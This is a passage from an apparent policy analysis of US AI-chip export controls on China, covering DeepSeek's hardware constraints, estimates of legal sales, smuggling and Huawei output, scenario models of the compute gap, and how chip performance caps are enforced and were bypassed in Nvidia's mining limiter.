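That estimate probably overstates this part of the cap's effect. The cap slowed only the links inside a server of eight chips. Much of V3's traffic went between servers, over a separate, slower network that the cap did not affect. Some of the 20 units handled that traffic, and an H100 cluster would have needed some of them too. But the estimate leaves out the engineers' time, and the team also had to avoid a common way of splitting a model among chips because it needs fast links. DeepSeek never repeated the run on H100s, so nobody has measured the full difference.

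Some of the team's complaints have nothing to do with export rules. For example, the H800 rounds 8-bit arithmetic too coarsely for training, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company says it installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints." It doesn't name the rules, but it was probably referring to the US decision in October 2023 to stop sales of the H800, seven months after the chip appeared. With 16,384 chips, DeepSeek could in theory have finished the V3 run in a week, or done eight times as much training in the same two months. If so, the end of H800 sales reduced DeepSeek's training capacity far more than the H800's cap did.

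### Training a model and running it

The H20's cap reduced its arithmetic speed rather than its link speed, and DeepSeek's published speeds can be used to estimate how well the H20 would run DeepSeek's V3 model. To answer a user, a chip first reads the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's competing machines, reports that each H800 in DeepSeek's service read 4,026 new prompt tokens a second or wrote 1,850 answer tokens a second. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and does about two operations with each.

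| Job on DeepSeek-V3 | Operations a second on each H800 | Share of the H800's peak | Share of the H20's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 386 trillion | 20% | 130% |
| Reading prompts | 298 trillion | 15% | 101% |
| Writing answers | 137 trillion | 7% | 46% |

The shares are fractions of each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H800 and 296 trillion for the H20. Even at its peak, an H20 could not match the speed the H800 actually reached in training or in reading prompts. If H20s had run at the same fraction of their peak as the H800s, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 of them to train V3 in the same 54 days, not counting any efficiency lost in coordinating so many chips.

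When writing answers, the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, as with the simple model in the last section. Besides the weights, it must fetch stored data about the conversation so far. Zhao and colleagues name memory access as the main bottleneck at this stage. Arithmetic speed is the limit in training and in reading prompts, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight many times per fetch.

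The H20 has faster memory than the H800, which helps it generate answers faster, but this advantage probably shrinks or disappears in a busy service like DeepSeek's. To keep it, the H20 would have to run at nearly half its peak computing speed, while V3's training reached only a fifth of the H800's peak. These estimates come from data sheets and H800 measurements, so tests on H20s could give somewhat different results.

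The two kinds of work also overlap more than they used to. Developers now improve a model after its main training by having it write large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, a method called reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of writing those answers as a critical bottleneck. An H20 could do that part, so a chip that is poor at training can still help to train a model. For V3, DeepSeek used only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours on improvement after the main training, known as post-training. A year later, its post-training budget was more than 10 per cent of the cost of the main training.

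### The models since then

DeepSeek was still using H800s more than two years after sales of the chip ended. The cost figures in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) come from H800s running its public service. The company rated V3.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, but also wrote that the gap between open models such as its own, whose weights anyone can download, and the best closed ones "appears to be widening". Both claims can be true if V3.2 did well on contest-style reasoning and worse on long, complicated tasks.

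DeepSeek disclosed less about its hardware as its models grew. The account of training in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) details the settings and data but names no chips. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its main run needed roughly three times the arithmetic of V3's. That run would have taken more than five months on the cluster that trained V3, so DeepSeek probably had more chips by then, or faster ones.

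DeepSeek put V4-Pro about three to six months behind the American frontier in reasoning. It published these results against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Best of the three American models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 |
| Repairing real software (SWE Verified) | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 67.9% | 75.1% |
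| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 57.9% | 75.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (Apex) | 38.3% | 60.9% |

V4-Pro matched the American models at programming contests. On the factual questions it beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which scored about 46 and 45 per cent, but fell far short of Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek had attributed V3.2's weaker world knowledge to using less computation in training, and this may also explain V4-Pro's gap to Gemini. The estimate of three to six months compares V4 only with released models, and American companies may have had better unreleased ones. In December 2026 the best Chinese models still seemed to be some months behind.

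#### Which chips trained them

Several sources suggest that Chinese developers trained their newest models on uncapped chips. In July 2026, the American government said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). Officials had made similar allegations about DeepSeek. They published no technical evidence.

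*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November, gives evidence that Chinese developers used Blackwell chips. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched for the hardware that would reproduce those traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while the companies' earlier models matched Hopper. The analysts confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

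They acknowledge that the fingerprint identifies only the machine that created the starting weights, so the months of training could have run elsewhere. But starting a model on one kind of chip and training it on another would be odd, and the result matches what officials had alleged.

Huawei's chips are also taking on some of the work. The Shenzhen government said that in June 2026 a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips for the later stages of training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). That is a much smaller job than training the model from scratch. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful at running models but struggling with training.

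DeepSeek now runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips in production and has released the software it uses to do so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It may also train its next generation of models on them, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Jensen Huang argued for selling to China on the grounds that customers who build on American chips stay with them. DeepSeek built on Nvidia chips for years, but it is now writing software that would let it stop using them.

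### What developers say about shortage

Chinese developers who praise their own efficiency also say that they are short of chips. The statements from DeepSeek are consistent over more than two years:

- In 2024 its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him.
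- In May 2025 Zhao and colleagues, with Liang among them, blamed regulation for the size of their cluster.
- In December 2025 the V3.2 team listed too little computation after the main training among the three main weaknesses of open models.
- In September 2026 Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

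Outside analysts Shan and Patel (2026) agree, writing in October in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

Liang has some interest in reporting a shortage. It explains why his models trail, gives investors a reason to pay for more hardware, and makes the company's results look more impressive. A Chinese company that was quietly getting restricted chips would also have reason to keep complaining. But the clearest admission, about the cluster of two thousand chips, is half a sentence in an engineering paper on network design, an unlikely place for lobbying. The V3.2 statement is the weakest of the four as evidence about American policy, because it concerns open models in general, including some that face no export controls.

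None of these statements distinguishes a shortage of chips from limits on their performance. Liang spoke of bans on shipments, and Zhao and colleagues discussed how many chips they could install. Only the account of the slower links directly concerns a performance cap, and the engineers mostly reported that they had worked around it.

### From a strong model to a failed cap

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models close to the frontier. That seems right, but the stronger claim that the cap failed depends on information missing from V3's published results.

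The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs and data. It also leaves out the cost of DeepSeek's R1-series reasoning model, whose abilities the team passed on to V3. Zhao and colleagues describe testing ideas first on models of 16 billion and 230 billion weights, because thorough testing at full size would have cost too much. So the figure reflects only the chips needed to train such a model once the developer knows how. Learning how takes many more chips, and a shortage probably hurts most at that stage, where its effects are hardest to see.

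There is no strong reason to doubt that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. DeepSeek could have bought the chips legally in 2023, and the fingerprint analysis matched its earlier model to the Hopper generation, though Hopper also includes the H100 and the method probably can't tell the two apart. But if DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their 2026 models on Blackwell, the strength of those models is evidence of how well uncapped chips reached China by other routes, and it doesn't show what developers can achieve with capped chips.

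The most important comparison is between V3 and what DeepSeek would have built without the cap. By DeepSeek's own figures, uncapped H100s would have saved about 15 per cent of its chip time and a good deal of engineering work. The design that made V3 cheap would have worked just as well on them. More chips would have given DeepSeek up to eight times the computation, and it is hard to say how much that would have improved the model. Llama used 11 times V3's chip-hours without doing better, but its design was less efficient, whereas DeepSeek would have kept its own.

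By this standard, the H800's cap failed. It didn't reduce the chip's computing speed, only the speed of the connections between chips, which skilled programmers could work around. The Bureau of Industry and Security in effect conceded this in October 2023, 14 months before V3 appeared, when it dropped interconnect from its rule. Chips sold in those seven months trained V3, and DeepSeek was still earning money from them at the end of 2025.

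The H20 is harder to judge because DeepSeek didn't train V3 on it. A developer would have needed nearly seven H20s to replace each H800, a real obstacle in training. DeepSeek used software to work around the H800's slow links, but it couldn't have made up for missing arithmetic that way. For running trained models to generate answers, however, the H20 was close to a full-strength chip. A government could call the cap a success if it feared only the training of new models, but not if it also worried about Chinese companies running models at large scale.

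Survivorship bias affects all of this evidence. DeepSeek published because it succeeded, but several other teams may have lost half their chip time to slow links, given up, and announced nothing. The H800's cap could have held back weaker developers while barely affecting the strongest one. That would be a poor result for Washington, which most wanted to slow the strongest developers.

DeepSeek may also have learned from working under the cap. The biggest saving in V3 came from its mixture of experts, a technique older than the export rules, so the rules did not cause it. But Zhao and colleagues say that they designed parts of the model, including the rearranged communication, around the H800's links. In the V4 paper, DeepSeek's engineers went further and advised chipmakers that faster links bring diminishing returns past a certain balance with arithmetic speed. They published the methods,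 so American developers can use them too.

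## Estimates of supply, smuggling and Chinese production

DeepSeek's engineers complained more about how few chips they could get than about the caps on them. Nobody publishes a reliable count of chips for China as a whole, so analysts estimate the number from company accounts, court cases, customs records and chip teardowns.

Most estimates use the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An H800 counts as 1 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit leaves out memory, which makes the H20 look much weaker at running models than it is.

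### What Nvidia sold

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives the fullest count of legal sales up to the end of 2025. The last column below divides each chip's memory bandwidth by the H100's.

| Chip | Sold to China | Units | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (uncut) | 2020 to 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 118,000 |
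| A800 | 2022 to 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 |
| H800 | 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,785,000 |

The three capped chips therefore gave China the arithmetic capacity of about 380,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of nearly two million. Arithmetic capacity matters more for training models, and memory bandwidth matters more for running them.

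Including AMD's chips, ChinaTalk estimates legal purchases at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The AMD portion looks too high. ChinaTalk credits the MI308X, AMD's counterpart to the H20, with two-thirds of an H100's speed, which would have put it far above the export threshold AMD designed it to meet. At the H20's speed relative to the H100, the 32,500 chips sold would add about 5,000 H100-equivalents rather than 21,500, which barely changes the total.

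Revenue figures are less complete. The H20 brought in almost $18 billion before the April 2025 ban, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute whose chip data ChinaTalk also uses. That is about $12,000 a chip. Nvidia sold no more H20s in China even after Washington reversed the ban, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

The best figure for the H200 is the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the period. An H200 probably costs more than an H20 and less than Nvidia's newer B300, which sells for roughly $40,000, so those sales would amount to somewhere between 60,000 and 200,000 chips. Reuters reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several of the large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, which suggests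 a total in the lower half of that range.

The 600,000 or so H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have about 30 per cent more computing power than all the American AI chips that China bought legally from 2020 to 2025. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and does not fit easily with Nvidia's accounts.

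### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington forecast in 2023 that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China a year. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a much higher estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

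The method, which later estimates also use, is a Monte Carlo simulation. The analysts give each unknown, such as the number of sellers or the size of a typical order, a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the totals gives the range of the estimate. The simulation combines the analysts' guesses carefully but can't make them more accurate.

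CNAS also made a rougher check by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. From the sellers' claims, it calculated that they had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate, or several may advertise the same chips, and CNAS calls the data patchy. CNAS's median estimate is that smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity and 6 per cent of the inference capacity that China acquired in 2024.

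In April 2026, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled to China. The first began with cases alleged by prosecutors or journalists, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI reduced the total because most of the allegations had not been tested in court and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method used the number of sellers in China and their likely volumes, and gave 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000.

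| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

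These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, counting every chip as an H100 although CNAS's mix included older A100s, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's model. The estimates also depend heavily on a few events. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of a single American prosecution involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

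Estimates of smuggling depend most on the assumed share that becomes known. Epoch AI assumed about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases imply eight times as many smuggled chips if that share is 10 per cent as if it is 80 per cent.

Trade records provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from one country in 2024 and 2025, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the $2.5 billion case, that would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. Customs records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but this estimate makes the very low end of these ranges hard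 to believe.

If the medians are roughly right, smuggled chips provided more total arithmetic capacity than all the capped chips combined. The H20s that Nvidia sold openly probably still provided much more total memory bandwidth than the smuggled chips.

### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC now makes many of their processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and would produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

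What limits Huawei at present is stacked memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI reconstructed the 2026 total from the memory Huawei can get:

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, not stacked; probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stacked, foreign; from old stocks or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Stacked, Chinese |
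| 950DT | 80,000 | Stacked, smuggled |

About a third of this Chinese production depends on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before the restriction took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made stacked memory, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute that favours tight controls, noted in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea.

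Analysts have disagreed about whether processors or memory hold Huawei back. The Institute for Progress quoted estimates that only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's Ascend chips were usable, against perhaps 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's Blackwell. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Epoch AI's reconstruction supports the view that memory is the tighter limit for now.

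Forecasts of Chinese output have tended to be too low. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress collected analysts' figures for Huawei's 2026 production, which ranged from the equivalent of about 240,000 to 610,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 is well above that range. The difference comes mostly from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to use slower memory that was easier to get. Each 950PR has about half an H100's arithmetic speed, so the 750,000 of them contribute around 375,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei had partly worked around a memory shortage that seemed to cap its output in 2025, much as DeepSeek had worked around slow links.

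Estimates for past years have also changed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited reported 2024 figures of 200,000 Huawei chips and about a million legally delivered Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk later put Huawei's total at 1.25 million over two years, which would leave 450,000 for 2024 if the company made 800,000 in 2025.

Other Chinese makers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, add about 200,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports a larger figure of 1.65 million AI chips delivered by Chinese companies in 2025. If those companies had most of the remaining 40 per cent of the market, Nvidia would have sold over two million chips that year, even though H20 sales ended in April. The 1.65 million probably includes many small cards, so it is a poor measure of computing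 power.

Chinese chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100. ChinaTalk counted the 910C as 77 per cent of an H100.

### The national total

Adding everything up, ChinaTalk arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

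| Where the computing came from | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Capped chips make up about a seventh of this. The largest and least certain item is rented computing, which neither a cap nor a border check affected. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use it for large training runs, citing the delay over long distances. As one reader pointed out, this seems mistaken, because the chips in a run have to be close to each other but not to the people who start it.

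A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. A speech on a Chinese government website put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. These estimates have wide ranges, so their agreement may be partly luck.

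Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI said that about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. The two figures for China are compatible because the first leaves out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, and including them raises it to 9 or 10 per cent.

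### With and without American sales

While the H200 decision was pending, Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the effect of further sales would depend mostly on how many chips were sold. It considered a few hundred thousand tolerable but several million not, because developers need computing for experiments and for serving customers as well as for large training runs. OpenAI, for example, spent most of its computing on research in 2024.

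The Institute for Progress built the best-known model of this for the B30A, a capped chip that never went on sale. The B30A would have had half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. The model is simple enough to redo by hand. It counts chips in B300-equivalents, each worth nearly four H100s, and assumes that American companies will make 6.89 million of them in 2026. It also assumes that the United States gets three-quarters of those that don't go to China, that US partners get the rest, and that China makes 167,000 of its own.

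With no sales and no smuggling, the United States gets 5.17 million and China 167,000, a ratio of 31 to 1. If smugglers take 4 per cent of American output, China gains about 276,000 and the ratio falls to 11.7 to 1. If Nvidia also sells to China on the scale it did before 2022, when the country provided 26 per cent of its revenue, China gains about 1.1 million and the ratio is 4 to 1. In the most extreme case, where every American chipmaker sells freely, China gets 1.1 times the American total.

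| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage | The same with Chinese output doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 | 15.5 |
| No sales, some smuggling | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| B30A sales at Nvidia's old share | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The right-hand column repeats the calculation, assuming China makes 334,000 B300-equivalents. That is closer to the newer evidence, since Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is about 230,000 and other makers may add half that amount. The result with sales hardly changes, but the result without them halves. The 31 to 1 lead that supporters of controls quote was never very reliable, because it is calculated by dividing by a small and uncertain number. It also assumes no smuggling. By the model's figures, smuggling at 4 per cent cuts the lead by more than half, even without legal sales.

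The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise for the H200. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as in the B30A case but get 70 per cent of the computing, and that the state would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. The American lead in computing made in 2026 would be 21 to 49 times with no sales or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited sales. The ranges are wide partly because it is unclear whether American developers can use the 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips offer and the H200 lacks.

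*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, the data centre of the American company xAI, had in March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month. These figures assume that one company gets all the chips, which no licence has allowed. By the same estimate, the stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would provide about twice the computing power Colossus 2 had in March. Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing power Colossus 2 had this autumn.

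Events since the H200 went on offer in January 2026 have tested some of these assumptions. The Institute for Progress had expected China to buy more than two million chips in a year without export limits. Washington set a limit, which CNAS (2026) put at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make that year. Actual sales seem to have been a small fraction of both the forecast and the limit. Huawei's output grew, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will make about as much computing power in 2026 as the whole American limit allows.

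The models were wrong about China's willingness to buy American chips. The Institute for Progress thought any Chinese restrictions on them would "likely be short-lived or reduced in scope", because China could not make enough of its own. A year later, Beijing was still restricting the H200, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

### Did sales slow China's chip industry?

Huang warned that refusing to sell would leave Huawei a protected market to grow in. This is right only if Chinese buyers choose fewer Chinese chips when they can get American ones, and Chinese makers produce fewer chips or improve them more slowly as a result.

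There is good evidence that buyers behave this way. By 2025, CNAS had counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China for which the hardware was known, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

The effect on production is much harder to see. Huawei made between 200,000 and 450,000 chips in 2024, when Nvidia was selling the H20 freely, then 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia sold very few. Output grew by a factor of 1.8 to 4 in 2025 and about 1.9 in 2026, so there is no clear sign that growth sped up after Nvidia's sales fell. This is roughly what we would expect if memory supply limited Huawei's output throughout, because Huawei could then sell every chip it made whether or not the H20 was available.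 The Institute for Progress also argues that while Chinese factories can't meet demand, American chips add to the country's supply without displacing Chinese ones.

That argument applies better to the number of chips than to their quality. Nvidia's software is good partly because demanding customers keep finding faults in it, and Chinese developers who have to use Ascends will find and report the faults in Huawei's. Epoch AI expects this to help Huawei if enough developers take part. Sales of the H800 and H20 probably delayed that help by letting the best Chinese engineers avoid Huawei's software. So Huang may be right that American chips kept Huawei's software weak, even if they had little effect on how many chips its suppliers could make.

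#### A drive older than the 2022 rules

The usual reply to Huang is that China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips. FDD cites a state investment fund for chips that started in 2014 and the industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, which called for breakthroughs in general-purpose chips. It also cites the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, which promised to foster the industry, and the next five-year plan, which named chip-design tools and manufacturing equipment.

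This shows that the 2022 rules did not start the drive, but we can't tell from it how fast the drive would have gone without them, a problem that also came up with India's PARAM. The last item on the list is weaker evidence than the others, because the plan for 2021 to 2025 came after the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019. Lewis argues that American limits on computers and processors in the 1990s had already inspired China to invest in chips, which would make even the 2014 fund partly a response to controls. He offers no evidence about what Chinese planners were thinking, so this is only a possibility.

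Beijing's behaviour may be the most useful evidence. It let companies buy about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025, despite those plans. Washington then banned the chip and lifted the ban within three months, and the Chinese authorities told companies to stop buying. Tom's Hardware links the instruction to remarks by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200 by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that the objections went beyond the risk of unstable supply. Many participants did not want the country's AI to depend on something that Washington could cut off at will.

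The controls, or at least their reversals, probably strengthened the people in Beijing who wanted to keep American chips out. By mid-2025 Huawei was also making more chips, which made it easier to refuse American ones, and refusing the H20 may have been a bargaining move in the trade dispute then under way.

#### The missing comparison

People on both sides also use "controls" for two policies that should have opposite effects on Chinese chip production. Refusing to sell AI chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while refusing to sell manufacturing equipment and stacked memory makes it harder for them to supply those customers. Washington has tightened both since 2022, and China has raised its subsidies over the same years, so any of these could explain a change in Huawei's output.

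Economists usually estimate the effect of a rule by comparing firms it affected with similar firms it did not affect. That is difficult here because every Chinese maker of AI chips faced the same rules at the same time. The models described above instead compare one projected future with another. They are built on the assumption that American sales leave Chinese production unchanged, so their results are not evidence for it.

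A better comparison might be with the older kinds of chip used in cars and household appliances. Washington left many of these unrestricted, while China pursued self-sufficiency in them under the same plans. If Chinese production of older chips grew about as fast as production of AI chips, the controls would explain little of the growth in AI chips. Beijing could also provide a test by releasing the 600,000 H200s. If Chinese developers then stopped adapting their software to Ascends, Huang's case would look much stronger. If they took the H200s but kept adapting their software, the Institute for Progress would have been right that sales only add to the total.

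### The cost to American firms

The American Action Forum lists compliance costs and lost market share among the drawbacks of controls, but does not quantify either. Nvidia's accounts show no obvious damage. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, to $115.8 billion, with almost none of it coming from China. American companies supplied 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

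Nvidia may still have lost revenue despite this growth, but the size of the loss depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. If China still provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and sales there did not replace sales elsewhere, the company would have taken in about $40 billion more in that quarter. At that rate, the loss would be $160 billion a year, more than three times what Huang said the whole Chinese market was worth in 2025. The true figure must be far lower, and could be close to zero while factories are short of capacity, since a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another customer on the waiting list.

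## Limits and security features inside chips

Analysts who estimate China's computing power count an H20 as 15 per cent of an H100. That assumes nobody can switch the H20's idle arithmetic units back on. Whether a buyer could do so depends on how the maker imposed the limit.

### Silicon, firmware and drivers

A chipmaker can build a limit into the silicon by leaving circuits out of the design or by permanently disconnecting them in the factory. The owner then has no practical way to add or reconnect them.

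Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and sets things like its clock speed. Chips usually accept new firmware only if it carries the maker's digital signature, so a limit in firmware is only as safe as the maker's signing key. The driver is the program on the host computer that lets other software use the chip. The owner controls that computer and can install a different driver, so a limit in the driver is the easiest to remove.

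One advantage of software limits for a government is that the chipmaker can change them after the sale. A chip with circuits disconnected in the factory would stay slow even if Washington relaxed its rules.

Nvidia's data sheets give the speeds of its capped chips but not how the company enforced each cap. None of the main counts of China's chips includes an H800 or H20 restored to full speed. This suggests that the caps held, though a company that had removed a cap would have good reason to keep quiet.

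### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The best public evidence about limits that rely partly on software comes from Nvidia's RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. In early 2021, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people to run a particular calculation as fast as possible, and graphics cards did it well. Miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have, so Nvidia built a limiter into the new RTX 3060 that halved its speed on that calculation.

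The limiter combined hardware, firmware and the driver. Brian Del Rizzo of Nvidia said in February that a "secure handshake" between the three prevented anyone from removing it. In March, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that removed the limiter. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, the company said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

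Nvidia put the limiter on later cards too. By August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner could reach about 70 per cent of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. In one test, an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million calculations a second, up from between 85 and 88 million. Owners of other models reported mixed results, and a couple of RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement.

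Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining was commercial. No law required it, and Nvidia sold the limited card at home as well as abroad. The limit separated gamers from miners, who could buy a special mining card without video outputs. The limited card was a damaged good in McAfee's terms, and breaking the limit affected Nvidia's sales strategy rather than anyone's security.

The limiter served Nvidia's aim reasonably well. Miners had to accept reduced speed for about a year, and Ethereum stopped paying for this kind of work in September 2022, four months after the full bypass. An imperfect limit can be good enough if it only has to last until demand falls, but demand for AI chips is unlikely to fall that quickly.

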